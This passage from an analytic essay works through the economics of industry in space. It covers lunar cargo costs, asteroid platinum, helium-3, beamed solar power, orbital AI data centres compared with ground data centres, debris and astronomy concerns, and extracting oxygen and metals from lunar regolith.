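Delivering that would take nine tanker flights, so each landing needs ten launches. Leaving the lander, half of a $90 million vehicle, on the Moon adds $450 a kilogram. Landed cargo would then cost about $1,450 a kilogram if reaching orbit costs $100 a kilogram, and about $10,450 if it costs $1,000. A lighter, purpose-built lander would need fewer tankers. Either figure would be far less than in 2025, when NASA paid Firefly Aerospace about $100 million to land some 94 kilograms of instruments, or more than $1 million a kilogram.

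At those prices, landing a 100-tonne seed would cost between $145 million and about $1 billion, which a large company could afford. The machines could cost far more. NASA's one-tonne Perseverance rover cost about $2.7 billion, and the launch was less than a tenth of that. Metzger and colleagues say that their estimate leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of steering the machines from Earth. Cheap launch helps indirectly, because designers who needn't save every gram can build heavier, simpler machines and replace them more often. Sathiaseelan describes this change in satellites, which operators once built to last 15 or 20 years.

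### Communications

Starlink shows that a business in space can make money. In 2025 SpaceX's communications division, which is mostly Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion on revenue of $11.4 billion. SpaceX estimates the market at $1.6 trillion a year, but that is spending it could compete for, and much of it now goes to cable and mobile companies on the ground.

To stay profitable, satellites must earn back the cost of building and launching them before they wear out. The blog Live in the Future points out that SpaceX adds the launch cost of Starlink satellites to their value in its accounts and writes it off over about five years, which can make a fast-growing network look more profitable than it is. Even so, the Starlink division's earnings before depreciation were $7.2 billion, more than the $4.2 billion it spent on new equipment.

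Communications satellites would create little demand for industry in space. SpaceX wants 100,000 of its new satellites, which weigh about 1.7 tonnes each. Replacing them every five years would require about 33,000 tonnes of launches a year, or about 3 percent of Musk's figure of a million tonnes, and factories on Earth can build them all. SpaceX instead justifies the million tonnes with orbital data centres.

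### Platinum from asteroids

Some asteroids are mostly iron and nickel, with traces of platinum and similar metals. The world uses about 250 tonnes of platinum a year. At $50,000 a kilogram, a round number within the range of prices in 2025, that market is worth $12.5 billion a year. The $10 quintillion value that press reports give for the asteroid Psyche is the amount of metal in it multiplied by today's prices, but selling that much metal would lower those prices.

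Suppose that a price cut of 1 percent persuades buyers to take half a percent more, and that existing mines keep producing. The price then falls with the square of the total supply:

new price = old price ÷ (new supply ÷ old supply)²

| Asteroid platinum sold each year | Price per kilogram | Asteroid miner's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tonnes | $41,300 | $1.0 billion |
| 250 tonnes | $12,500 | $3.1 billion |
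| 2,500 tonnes | $413 | $1.0 billion |

On these assumptions, the miner could earn at most $3.1 billion a year, and selling 2,500 tonnes would bring in no more than selling 25. The model underestimates the revenue from large deliveries. Many mines on Earth would close as the price fell, which would limit the fall, and people would find new uses for very cheap platinum, as they did for aluminium when its price collapsed in the late nineteenth century. But new uses take years to develop, and the miner would have to finance the first deliveries in the meantime.

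The miner would also have to process 50 tonnes of asteroid metal for each kilogram of platinum, even if the metal held 20 grams per tonne, several times more than typical ore on Earth. At $12,500 a kilogram, the platinum in each tonne would be worth $250, which would have to cover mining, refining and the trip home. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission cost about $1.2 billion and brought back 122 grams of an asteroid. A mining company would spread its costs over much more material, but it would still need heat shields and a way to land.

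### Propellant sold in space

Using material in space avoids the cost of returning it to Earth and competition from cheap supplies on the ground. Water is almost worthless on Earth, but in orbit it's worth whatever a customer would otherwise pay to launch it. Solar power can split it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket engines.

The market hardly exists yet. If ships like the one above made 100 Moon landings a year, they would need 90,000 tonnes of propellant in orbit. That would be worth $90 billion at $1,000 a kilogram but only $9 billion at $100. A supplier can make a profit only if mining, processing and delivering propellant costs less than launching it from Earth, and if it has customers whose ships can use it.

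The main objection is that the supplier needs cheap launch to get its equipment into space, but cheap launch also lowers the price of the propellant it sells. In 2016 the rocket company United Launch Alliance said it would pay $3,000 a kilogram for propellant in low Earth orbit. A Starship that could launch propellant for $100 a kilogram would destroy that business. The prospects are better for selling propellant on the Moon, where bringing it from Earth would cost at least ten times as much as launching it to low Earth orbit. Oxygen makes up nearly four-fifths of Starship's propellant by mass, and lunar rock contains plenty of it.

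### Helium-3

Helium-3 is a rare form of helium that laboratories use to cool quantum computers to within a fraction of a degree of absolute zero. The Sun has been depositing it in the Moon's soil for billions of years. On Earth it sells for roughly $2,500 a litre of gas, or about $19 million a kilogram, so the cost of transporting it from the Moon hardly matters.

Few people need helium-3, though. In 2025 the refrigerator maker Bluefors agreed to buy up to 10,000 litres a year from Interlune, a company that plans to mine the Moon. That much gas weighs only 1.3 kilograms and would be worth about $25 million. At a concentration of four parts per billion, a kilogram of helium-3 requires at least 250,000 tonnes of regolith, so each tonne dug up and heated would yield about $75 worth of gas.

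Helium-3 enthusiasts usually have fusion power in mind, which would be a far larger market. Fusing a kilogram of helium-3 with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, would release about 163 gigawatt-hours of energy. If a power station turned 60 percent of that into electricity and sold it at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would earn about $4.9 million. Helium-3 would therefore be worth about a quarter of its present price as a fuel, even if the reactor were free. Nobody has built a commercial fusion reactor, and this reaction needs much higher temperatures than the one most developers are pursuing.

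### Solar power beamed to Earth

Satellites could sell solar power to customers on Earth, where electricity is a market worth trillions of dollars a year. A satellite would collect sunlight almost without interruption, turn it into microwaves and send them to a receiver on the ground. SpaceX says that panels in orbit produce more than five times as much energy as panels of the same area on Earth. But even a very good microwave link would lose about half the power.

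SpaceX hopes to get 100 watts of computing from each kilogram of its data-centre satellites. If a power satellite generated 100 watts per kilogram and delivered half of that, each kilogram would supply about 440 kilowatt-hours a year. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would earn $22 a year. For an investor who wants a 10 percent return, 20 years of that income would be worth about $190 today. That $190 would have to pay for building the kilogram, launching it, assembling it in orbit and putting up the receiver, but even mass-produced satellites cost something like $1,000 a kilogram to build.

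NASA estimated in 2024 that two possible designs for solar power satellites would deliver electricity at 61 cents and $1.59 a kilowatt-hour, many times the price of solar power on the ground. Supporters reply that launch will get cheaper and that factories on the Moon could make most of the satellite. Both would cut the cost a great deal, but solar panels and batteries on the ground are getting cheaper too.

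### Why waiting is expensive

The $190 is so much less than the $440 the kilogram would earn over 20 years because investors discount later income. They could put their money elsewhere and earn interest while they waited:

value today = future income ÷ (1 + interest rate)^years

*Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting* (Ellery, 2017) puts the average annual return on investments over the previous 50 years at 10 percent. At that rate, $1 billion received in 20 years is worth about $149 million today, and $1 billion received in 30 years is worth about $57 million. If the project has only a one in ten chance of working, its expected value is a tenth of those amounts.

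Ellery argues that self-replicating machines avoid this problem because their numbers can grow faster than interest accumulates. If each machine makes two copies in every generation, 13 generations produce more than two million machines. The arithmetic is sound, since output that doubles every year grows in value by 82 percent a year even after discounting at 10 percent. But the argument assumes that buyers will take all the output at a steady price, and the platinum example shows how quickly that assumption can fail. Growth also can't start until the first machine has copied itself, and ten years of development would cut the present value of all later output by 61 percent at the same discount rate.

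### What happened to the asteroid miners

Planetary Resources, backed by Google's Larry Page and Eric Schmidt, announced in 2012 that it would mine asteroids. It launched two small test satellites but ran short of money without reaching an asteroid, and in 2018 ConsenSys, a blockchain company, bought it. Its rival Deep Space Industries, which started in 2013, also never reached an asteroid, and turned to selling thrusters for small satellites before Bradford Space bought it.

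AstroForge, founded in 2022, aims to mine asteroids for platinum-group metals. It launched a small refinery experiment in 2023 but couldn't get it to work. In February 2025 it launched a probe called Odin to inspect an asteroid and soon lost contact with it. No company has yet sold any asteroid material, and government missions have brought back less than 130 grams in total. SpaceX's prospectus lists asteroid mining last among "future markets".

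None of these companies got as far as mining, so their failures are little evidence about whether asteroid mining can work. They show how hard it is to keep a business going for a decade or more without income. TransAstra, founded in 2015, has lasted longer partly by winning government contracts for related technology.

### What full automation would change

Under full automation, AI and robots could do every task in production, including physical work, which would greatly weaken the limits set by labour costs. A Starship contains roughly 400 tonnes of metal, mostly stainless steel. As raw material, that metal would cost under $2 million, or about 2 percent of the $90 million vehicle. Much of the rest is wages at SpaceX or its suppliers. Automation would also cut the costs that Metzger and colleagues leave out, and might make it worthwhile to process a tonne of asteroid for $250 of platinum.

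Robots wouldn't reduce the 900 tonnes of propellant needed for a Moon landing or stop the price of platinum from falling if space mining greatly increased the supply. They would also help competitors on Earth, where they could dig deeper platinum mines and cover deserts with solar panels, so space would gain an advantage only where Earth runs short of something, such as land or sunlight.

Waiting for a return could even become more expensive. If a robot factory on Earth could double in size every year, investors would want a similar return from the Moon, and 10 percent would be too low to attract them. But once a self-sustaining machine industry was running, it wouldn't need to sell anything to Earth, because it would use most of what it made. Somebody would only have to pay for the development and the seed, and accept no income for a long time while the industry they owned grew.

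## Can computing in orbit compete with computing on the ground?

A satellite that beams power to Earth would lose half of it on the way, and the rest would sell for perhaps 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. An orbital data centre, meaning satellites that run AI chips on solar power, would use the electricity in orbit and send down only the results. In 2025 an Nvidia H100, then a common AI chip, rented for roughly $2 an hour and drew about a kilowatt, including its share of the server's power, so each kilowatt-hour brought in about $2. Much of that has to pay for the chip, but computing still looks like the best candidate so far for a product that could fund a large industry in space.

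It also has at least one likely customer. SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. SpaceX's AI division spent $12.7 billion on equipment in 2025, three times as much as the division that runs Starlink.

### The case for orbit

A satellite can stay in sunlight almost all the time by orbiting above the line between day and night. This path, called a dawn-dusk orbit, turns by about one degree a day to keep pace with the Earth's motion around the Sun. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground.

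It also needs hardly any batteries, which saves more than the extra sunlight does. A solar plant on the ground that ran a data centre day and night with no other source of power would cost about $20,300 per kilowatt, and batteries would make up 69 percent of that. Adding a gas turbine for bad weather cuts the cost to about $5,590. Starlink-type panels for one kilowatt of continuous power in orbit would weigh 17.56 kilograms and cost $1,198 to make, so at a launch price of $250 a kilogram they would match the plant with the turbine:

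17.56 × 250 + 1,198 ≈ $5,590

An orbital data centre needs no land and no grid connection, which can take five years to get in many parts of the United States. Local opponents had blocked or delayed an estimated $98 billion of American data-centre projects by mid-2025. But companies on the ground can also avoid waiting for the grid. xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 122 days, and brought in gas generators to help power it. To be fair, an orbital data centre should therefore be compared with a ground site that makes its own power.

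### SpaceX's AI1

SpaceX calls its planned constellation Starmind and its first satellite design AI1. SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists AI1's computing power as 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, and reports give one figure or the other. The satellite would be 70 metres across and orbit at 600 kilometres. Musk compared its power draw to that of a single rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to TechSpot (2026). *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform for these satellites that it is designing with SpaceX.

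SpaceX gives the satellite's efficiency as 70 kilowatts per ton, or about 14 kilograms per kilowatt. Forethought's most optimistic designs need 8.4 kilograms of solar panel and 2.8 kilograms of radiator per kilowatt, which would leave only about three kilograms for the chips, lasers, thrusters and frame. The rack of Nvidia chips described earlier weighs almost 12 kilograms per kilowatt on its own. Much of that is steel and copper that a satellite could do without, so 14 kilograms isn't impossible, but SpaceX would have to make every part very light.

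### Google's Project Suncatcher

Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025. Its satellites would carry TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for its own data centres, and fly in tight groups. The example design has 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, according to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026).

The satellites would fly so close together to make their communication links faster. Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange results at every step. Inside a recent Nvidia rack, each chip can exchange more than 14 terabits a second with the others, but commercial laser links between satellites carry at most about 0.1 terabits a second over thousands of kilometres. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a nearby receiver catches far more of the light and can use the fast equipment built for optical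 fibre. Google has reached 1.6 terabits a second this way, but only on a laboratory bench. In orbit, the satellites would also have to hold formation and keep their lasers aimed at one another.

Inference, running a trained model to answer requests, is much easier to move to orbit than training. A rack-sized satellite can handle many requests on its own, and the signal takes only a few milliseconds to reach the ground. Forethought expects the first orbital data centres to do only inference. The company Starcloud wants to avoid laser links by docking 40-megawatt modules to a shared spine, but nobody has assembled anything like that in space.

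Google has also tested its Trillium TPU for radiation tolerance in a proton beam. A chip orbiting at 550 kilometres behind ten millimetres of aluminium would receive a dose of about 7.5 grays over five years. In the tests, the memory began to malfunction at 20 grays, and no chip had failed permanently by 150. Google also measured about one uncorrectable error per ten million inferences, which hardly matters for a chatbot. The tests were small, but they suggest that radiation won't rule out using ordinary AI chips in low orbits.

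### What has flown

By December 2026 only small satellites had run AI chips in orbit. Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one H100 in 2025. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites and has run Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba. Google's prototype, built with the satellite company Planet, launched on 1 October 2026 with four TPUs (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*).

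The large systems are still plans. SpaceX expects to start launching its AI satellites "as early as 2028". Google has booked Blue Origin's large New Glenn rocket to launch its Suncatcher satellites in the first quarter of 2029, and each satellite should have about as much computing capacity as one data-centre rack (EconoTimes, *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch*, 2026). Google calls Suncatcher a "long-term moonshot" (Beals, *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*, 2026).

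### The cost of a kilowatt-year

A kilowatt-year is one kilowatt of computing running for a year. The chips cost about the same in orbit as on the ground, so the comparison starts with all the other costs.

On the ground, electricity costs about $770 a year per kilowatt of computing, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour plus 10 percent for cooling. A building with its cooling and electrical equipment costs around $12,000 per kilowatt and lasts 20 years, which adds $600 a year. Staff and upkeep might bring the annual total to $1,500.

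In orbit, the owner pays to build the satellite and launch it:

cost per kilowatt-year = (14 × launch price + 11 × building price) ÷ 4

Both prices are in dollars per kilogram. The 14 is AI1's mass per kilowatt, and the 11 is roughly the part of that mass that isn't computer. The 4 is the number of years' worth of computing that the chips would deliver in five years without repairs. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of the chips fail each year, as in a large cluster that Meta ran on the ground, where technicians replaced them. In orbit, 38 percent would have failed after five years. On average, about 80 percent would be working during that time, which is equivalent to all of them working for four years.

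| Launch price per kg | Satellite built at $1,000 per kg | Satellite built at $300 per kg |
|---|---|---|
| $1,600 | $8,350 | $6,425 |
| $200 | $3,450 | $1,525 |
| $100 | $3,100 | $1,175 |
| $50 | $2,925 | $1,000 |

For now, whether computing in orbit can compete depends on the launch price. At $1,600 a kilogram, roughly SpaceX's own cost for a Falcon 9 flight, computing in orbit costs at least four times as much as computing on the ground. Electricity on the ground would have to rise to about 60 cents a kilowatt-hour before even the cheaper satellite could compete.

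Mass-produced satellites cost about $1,000 a kilogram to build today, and at that price computing in orbit would cost more than computing on the ground even if launches were free. If satellites cost $300 a kilogram, orbit would break even at a launch price of about $190 a kilogram. Including interest at 8 percent would raise the break-even price to about $250, because the ground operator has to finance a building for 20 years. Forethought prices the solar panels at less than $100 a kilogram, so $300 for the whole satellite may be achievable, but nobody has built one at that cost.

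Google's paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), gives a similar threshold. It estimates that the cost of launching satellites could roughly match what data centres on the ground spend on power once launch prices fall to $200 a kilogram or less, which Google expects by the mid-2030s. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites, so reaching $200 looks necessary for orbit to compete, but not sufficient.

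Mass per kilowatt matters as much as the launch price, because multiplying the two gives the cost of launching each kilowatt. Forethought's slow scenario needs 1,095 Starship flights to launch four gigawatts. With 150 tonnes on each flight, that is about 41 kilograms per kilowatt, nearly three times SpaceX's figure for AI1. At that mass and a launch price of $200 a kilogram, launch alone would cost $2,050 per kilowatt-year, more than the total cost on the ground.

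### Why cheap power saves so little

The chips cost far more than the power. Forethought puts computing hardware at $25,600 per kilowatt. Spread over four years' worth of computing, that is $6,400 per kilowatt-year, which raises the ground total to about $7,900. Electricity is therefore a tenth of the cost of AI computing on the ground, so free sunlight can save at most a tenth. Most of the other possible savings come from doing without the building.

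This makes the failure rate important. If 15 percent of chips failed each year in orbit instead of 9, the chips would cost about $1,050 more per kilowatt-year, which is more than the electricity bill on the ground. Orbit has no dust or humidity, which should help, but chips there must survive the launch and then years of radiation. Nobody has flown enough of them to measure the rate. Google's four TPUs can show whether the design works, but an operator would need to watch hundreds of chips for a year or more to tell a 9 percent failure rate from 15 percent.

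Faster deployment could justify a higher price for computing in orbit. A company with $25,600 of chips per kilowatt sitting in a warehouse loses far more by waiting a year for electricity than by paying double for it. If ground sites ran short of turbines, land or permits, orbital computing could win customers before it became cheaper. But rocket launches need permits too. Forethought counts approval for 145 Starship launches a year across all sites, enough for about half a gigawatt of computing by its estimate, or about one and a half gigawatts with satellites as light as AI1.

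### When the costs might match

Musk and Philip Johnston, the head of Starcloud, are both optimistic about computing in space, and both run companies that need investors to share that view. In January 2026 Musk called it a "no-brainer" and expected it to be the cheapest option within two or three years. In Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, Johnston predicts that companies will be spending close to a trillion dollars a year on data centres in space within ten years.

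SpaceX was more careful in its stock-market flotation filing, which warned that its orbital AI projects "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). The filing shows that the company won't vouch for Musk's date when it could be liable for getting it wrong. The warning isn't evidence that SpaceX privately expects to fail, because US law requires such warnings and they protect companies from lawsuits.

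Forethought's analysis, from May 2026, is the most detailed independent estimate. It compares the full cost of a gigawatt over five years, chips included:

| Data centre | Cost per gigawatt over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, on the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar and gas | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, own solar and batteries | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
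| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

In the orbital rows, equipment also gets lighter as launch gets cheaper, so the launch price explains only part of the difference. Forethought expects computing in orbit to cost the same as on the ground when launch costs around $100 a kilogram, which Starship would reach if each booster and upper stage flew ten times. If Starship stays on track, that could happen between 2029 and 2031. Forethought doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030 but thinks much of what companies build during the 2030s could go there.

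A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Will we really put data centers in space* thought these assumptions favoured orbit too much. The model retires all the chips after five years. If older chips still have some value then, a ground operator can keep using them, while a satellite's owner may have to let them burn up. The commenter also doubted that about $4 billion per gigawatt would pay for the thrusters, control systems, laser links and assembly that thousands of satellites need. The table of costs per kilowatt-year supports the second objection, since satellites at today's prices never break even.

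In Forethought's slow scenario, companies launch about four gigawatts in 2031, compared with perhaps 100 gigawatts built on the ground by 2030. The fast scenario puts up to 100 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030, which would require more than 10,000 Starship flights in 2028. Starship was flying about once every two months in late 2026, so the fast scenario already looks unachievable. A date in the early or middle 2030s seems more plausible, if SpaceX can reuse the upper stage and build satellites several times more cheaply than anyone does now.

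### A million satellites

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, approved up to a million of SpaceX's Starmind satellites. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) gives the deadlines as one satellite by November 2033, 10 percent of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. At 120 kilowatts each, a million satellites would supply 120 gigawatts, about a quarter of average US electricity use. SpaceX had a little over 11,000 satellites in orbit at the time of the approval, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

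SpaceX's record on collisions is good so far. Forethought reports no confirmed loss of a Starlink satellite to debris in about 27,000 satellite-years. The satellites steer themselves to avoid collisions more than 300,000 times a year, or 35 to 40 times each. At that rate per satellite, a million satellites would make more than one avoidance manoeuvre every second.

The rate would probably go up, though, because a hundred times as many satellites make ten thousand times as many pairs that could collide. Satellites in the same orbit pose little danger to each other, but neighbouring orbits cross near the poles. One operator can coordinate working satellites, so the greater danger comes from dead ones that can't steer. If 1 percent of a million satellites failed in orbit, there would be 10,000 dead ones, nearly as many as all the satellites SpaceX has in orbit now. Enough collisions could start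 a chain reaction called Kessler syndrome, in which fragments from each crash cause more crashes until some orbits become unusable.

Spreading the satellites over more altitudes would reduce the crowding, and the FCC has allowed SpaceX to use 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). But debris lasts longer in higher orbits. At 500 kilometres, thin air usually drags a dead satellite down within several years, whereas debris at 1,000 kilometres can stay up for centuries. Radiation also increases quickly with altitude. At 800 kilometres, a chip behind ten millimetres of aluminium absorbs 10 to 20 grays a year, so within two years it would reach the dose at which Google's memory began to behave irregularly. Forethought estimates that 20 millimetres of shielding would cost $200,000 to launch at $500 a kilogram. That implies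 400 kilograms of shielding, which would add about a fifth to AI1's mass.

Satellites that do come down on schedule burn up and leave aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere. Researchers suspect that this could damage the ozone layer, but they don't yet know how badly. Replacing a million satellites every five years would mean about 550 burning up each day. Forethought estimates that even 100 gigawatts of orbital computing would deposit 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide as the large constellations already planned.

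### The night sky

The American Astronomical Society said the FCC's decision left it "disheartened and dismayed". A satellite is visible when it is in sunlight and the ground below is dark, and satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit are nearly always in sunlight. If a million of them were spread evenly around the Earth at 600 kilometres, about 43,000 would be above the horizon from any one place, compared with the few thousand stars visible without a telescope. They would actually be concentrated along the line between day and night, so an observer would see fewer at midnight and more at dusk and dawn, when astronomers look for asteroids that orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does.

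Darker coatings and careful pointing can make satellites too faint for the naked eye, but large telescopes would still record their trails. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction, so these objections don't currently limit the number of American satellites. A later government or another country could act on them.

### What the satellites would pay for

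A million AI1 satellites, replaced every five years, would require launching 340,000 to 430,000 tonnes a year, at least ten times as much as SpaceX's planned Starlink network would. Income from a business of that size could pay for the rockets, launch pads and factories that make launches cheap, which would also benefit anyone who later wanted to send a seed to the Moon.

Computing in orbit would still be Earth-dependent robotic industry. Workers and robots on Earth would build every satellite, and the chips would come from the same factories that supply data centres on the ground. The satellites wouldn't mine, refine or build anything, and their owners would replace broken ones instead of repairing them. The business could therefore be very profitable without anyone learning how to run a factory in space.

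SpaceX's longer-term plans call for such factories. It hopes that a presence on the Moon will let it add a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of AI computing every year. At 14 kilograms per kilowatt, that much hardware would weigh 14 million tonnes. This is 14 times the mass Musk says Starship will one day launch each year, so most of the hardware would have to be made from lunar rock.

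## Can machines make what they need from lunar and asteroid material?

Lunar factories making 14 million tonnes of satellites a year would have to mine most of their material on the Moon. SpaceX plans to extract aluminium, titanium and silicon from regolith and ship the chips from Earth, according to Fortune (2026). The Moon has vast amounts of all three elements but very little carbon, nitrogen or copper. Nobody has yet produced metal or oxygen there.

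### What is in the ground

The table gives rough percentages by mass. The lunar figures come mainly from Crawford's *Lunar Resources* (2014) and *Modeling energy requirements for oxygen production on the Moon* (Leger, Ghaffari-Tabrizi and colleagues, 2025), and most of the asteroid figures come from meteorites. The maria are the Moon's dark lava plains, and the highlands are its older, paler crust.

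| | Lunar highlands | Lunar maria | Carbonaceous asteroids | Stony asteroids | Metallic asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35–40 | Almost none |
| Silicon | 20 | 20 | 11–13 | 17–19 | Almost none |
| Aluminium | 10–18 | 5–8 | 1 | 1 | Almost none |
| Iron | 4 | 14–17 | 18–22 | 19–28 | 80–95 |
| Titanium | Under 1 | Up to 8 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| Carbon | 0.01 | 0.01 | Up to 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
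| Water | Almost none outside polar ice | Almost none | Up to 20 | Under 1 | None |

About three-quarters of known asteroids are carbonaceous, though stony ones are more common near the Earth. In a metallic asteroid the iron is already metal, so a furnace only has to melt it. Nearly all the metal in lunar rock is chemically bound to oxygen, so a factory must use energy to separate the two.

The Moon's ice lies near its poles, in craters whose floors get no sunlight. In 2009 NASA crashed a spent rocket stage into one of them, Cabeus, and measured 5.6 ± 2.9 percent water in the ground where the stage hit. If every permanently shadowed area held that much, Crawford calculates, the top metre alone would contain 2.9 billion tonnes of water. But the 5.6 percent comes from a single crater, and machines mining the ice would have to work in the dark at temperatures as low as −230 °C.

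### What the Moon lacks

Away from the poles, most of the Moon's hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen arrived as particles from the Sun that lodged in the soil. Soil samples contain an average of 46 parts per million of hydrogen, 124 of carbon and 81 of nitrogen.

Making plastics from lunar regolith would take a lot of material and energy because regolith contains so little carbon. A tonne of polyethylene contains about 860 kilograms of carbon, while a cubic metre of regolith contains about 206 grams. Machines would have to process about 4,200 cubic metres of regolith, or 6,900 tonnes, to make one tonne of plastic, even if they recovered all the carbon. Heating a cubic metre enough to drive out most of its gases takes about 280 kilowatt-hours, so a one-megawatt power plant would need about 50 days to supply the heat for that tonne.

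In the 1990s, the engineer Robert Zubrin used this scarcity to argue against building manufacturing colonies on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues reply that the polar ice holds plenty of all three elements. The plume from Cabeus did contain ammonia and several carbon compounds, so their answer is a good one for a factory near the poles, if other craters resemble Cabeus.

A lunar factory could also use less of the elements that are scarce on the Moon, such as carbon. Metal, glass and ceramics can replace many plastic parts. NASA is developing a recyclable plastic made by bacteria for use on the Moon (Bausback, 2026, *Under the Microscope*), though the bacteria would still need a source of carbon. Oils and greases also contain carbon, but a few kilograms from Earth would last a long time.

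Copper makes up only about ten parts per million of lunar soil, compared with about 6,000 in a typical ore on Earth. Thicker aluminium wire can replace copper wire. Calcium is another option because it conducts well and, although it corrodes at once in air, it does not corrode in a vacuum. Strong permanent magnets are harder to replace. Ellery, in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, judges that making them from lunar material is unrealistic because even the Moon's richest soils contain too little of the rare-earth metals, and proposes motors that use coils instead.

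Scarcity matters less for chemicals that a factory recycles. For example, carbon compounds can be used to extract oxygen from the minerals in regolith. In tests covered by *A Comprehensive Review of Lunar-based Manufacturing and Construction* (2024), at most 1.7 kilograms of carbon remained in the processed soil for each tonne of oxygen produced. At that rate, a plant making 100 tonnes of oxygen a year would lose at most 170 kilograms of carbon, which it could easily import.

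### From regolith to a solar cell

Molten regolith electrolysis needs no chemicals from Earth, only electricity. Blue Origin is developing a version called Blue Alchemist, which Marks (2026) describes in the magazine Aerospace America.

Robots dig up and crush regolith, and a reactor heats it to about 1,600 °C. Heating and melting each kilogram takes roughly 0.6 kilowatt-hours. The melt conducts electricity, so the reactor can pass a current through it between two electrodes. Oxygen bubbles off at one electrode, while metals and silicon collect at the other.

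The voltage determines which element comes out. In theory, iron oxide breaks up at about 0.7 volts, silicon oxide at 1.5 and aluminium oxide at 1.9. Blue Origin therefore plans to raise the voltage in stages and tap off iron, then silicon, then aluminium. The remaining material forms glass.

Each kilogram of oxygen requires a fixed amount of electric charge, which gives a simple formula for the energy:

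kilowatt-hours per kilogram of oxygen = 3.35 × voltage ÷ share of the current that releases oxygen

A perfect reactor at 2 volts would use 6.7 kilowatt-hours, plus the energy for melting. Real reactors need a higher voltage because the melt resists the current, although the resulting heat helps keep it molten.

The silicon then has to be extremely pure. Blue Origin has reported a purity of more than 99.999 percent, according to *Selecting the Most Promising Oxygen Extraction from Lunar Regolith Technology* (Strange and Addo, 2024). To make a solar cell, machines must form the silicon into thin layers, add traces of elements such as boron and phosphorus, attach aluminium contacts and put glass on top. The company calculates that without the glass, radiation would destroy the panels within "a few tens of days".

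Blue Origin's Blue Alchemist system passed a NASA design review in September 2025. In *Blue Alchemist Hits Major Milestone Toward Permanent and Sustainable Lunar Infrastructure*, the company announced a test in simulated lunar conditions for 2026. The system would make a solar cell from imitation regolith in a vacuum chamber, without human intervention.

Even a successful test would leave open how long a reactor can last. Strange and Addo report that the melt's electrical resistance can rise over time, so the reactor may need added chemicals after all. The electrodes must also survive the heat and the oxygen. Electrolysis in molten salt works at about 950 °C and has extracted 96 percent of the oxygen from imitation regolith, but the salt would have to come from Earth and the process wears away its electrodes. Strange and Addo scored eight methods out of 72, and the top six were within five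 points of one another, so no method is clearly best yet.

The other problem is getting enough power to start. Blue Origin says useful chemical processing needs at least about a megawatt. The company's planned 20-metre lunar solar tower would supply a little over 10 kilowatts (Dossett, 2026, *Blue Origin unveils huge 'Power Tower' to boost solar electricity*), so a megawatt would take nearly a hundred of them. NASA will probably keep bringing its lunar power equipment from Earth for at least a decade, according to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #245*.

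### Energy per kilogram

Leger and colleagues modelled a different process, in which hydrogen reacts with the mineral ilmenite at about 900 °C to make iron and water. Electricity then splits the water into oxygen and hydrogen, and the plant reuses the hydrogen. If the regolith is 10 percent ilmenite, making each kilogram of liquid oxygen takes about 24 kilowatt-hours. Digging uses about 0.01 percent of that energy, and the chemical steps use more than 90 percent. On the model's assumptions, each kilogram of oxygen requires about 400 kilograms of regolith.

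In late 2024, NASA's Kennedy Space Center and the company Lunar Resources ran the best test of molten regolith electrolysis, melting 25 kilograms of imitation regolith in a vacuum chamber (Toro Medina, Meier and colleagues, 2026, *Large-Scale Demonstration of Molten Regolith Electrolysis for Oxygen Production*). Tomaswick (2026, *Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing*) reports that the reactor ran at 210 amps and 45 volts and made 575 grams of oxygen in nine hours. That is about 150 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of oxygen, not counting two days of preheating.

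A steady current of 210 amps can release at most about 565 grams of oxygen in nine hours. Allowing for rounding, nearly all the current therefore went into releasing oxygen. The process was inefficient because the voltage was more than 20 times the theoretical minimum, and most of that energy was lost as heat. A larger reactor has less surface area relative to its volume and would keep more of the heat, so it should need much less energy per kilogram.

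Small experiments can look very wasteful of energy. Researchers used concentrated sunlight to heat a 3.38-gram pellet until it gave off 35 milligrams of oxygen, or about 31 milligrams per kilowatt-hour, according to Space Settlement Progress' *Extraction of oxygen from lunar regolith using solar pyrolysis* (2026).

| Source of oxygen | Kilowatt-hours per kilogram | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Polar ice | 11 | Model |
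| Ilmenite and hydrogen | 24 | Model |
| Other methods using regolith | 18 to 35 | Estimates from 1993 |
| Molten regolith electrolysis | About 150 | Test with 25 kilograms |
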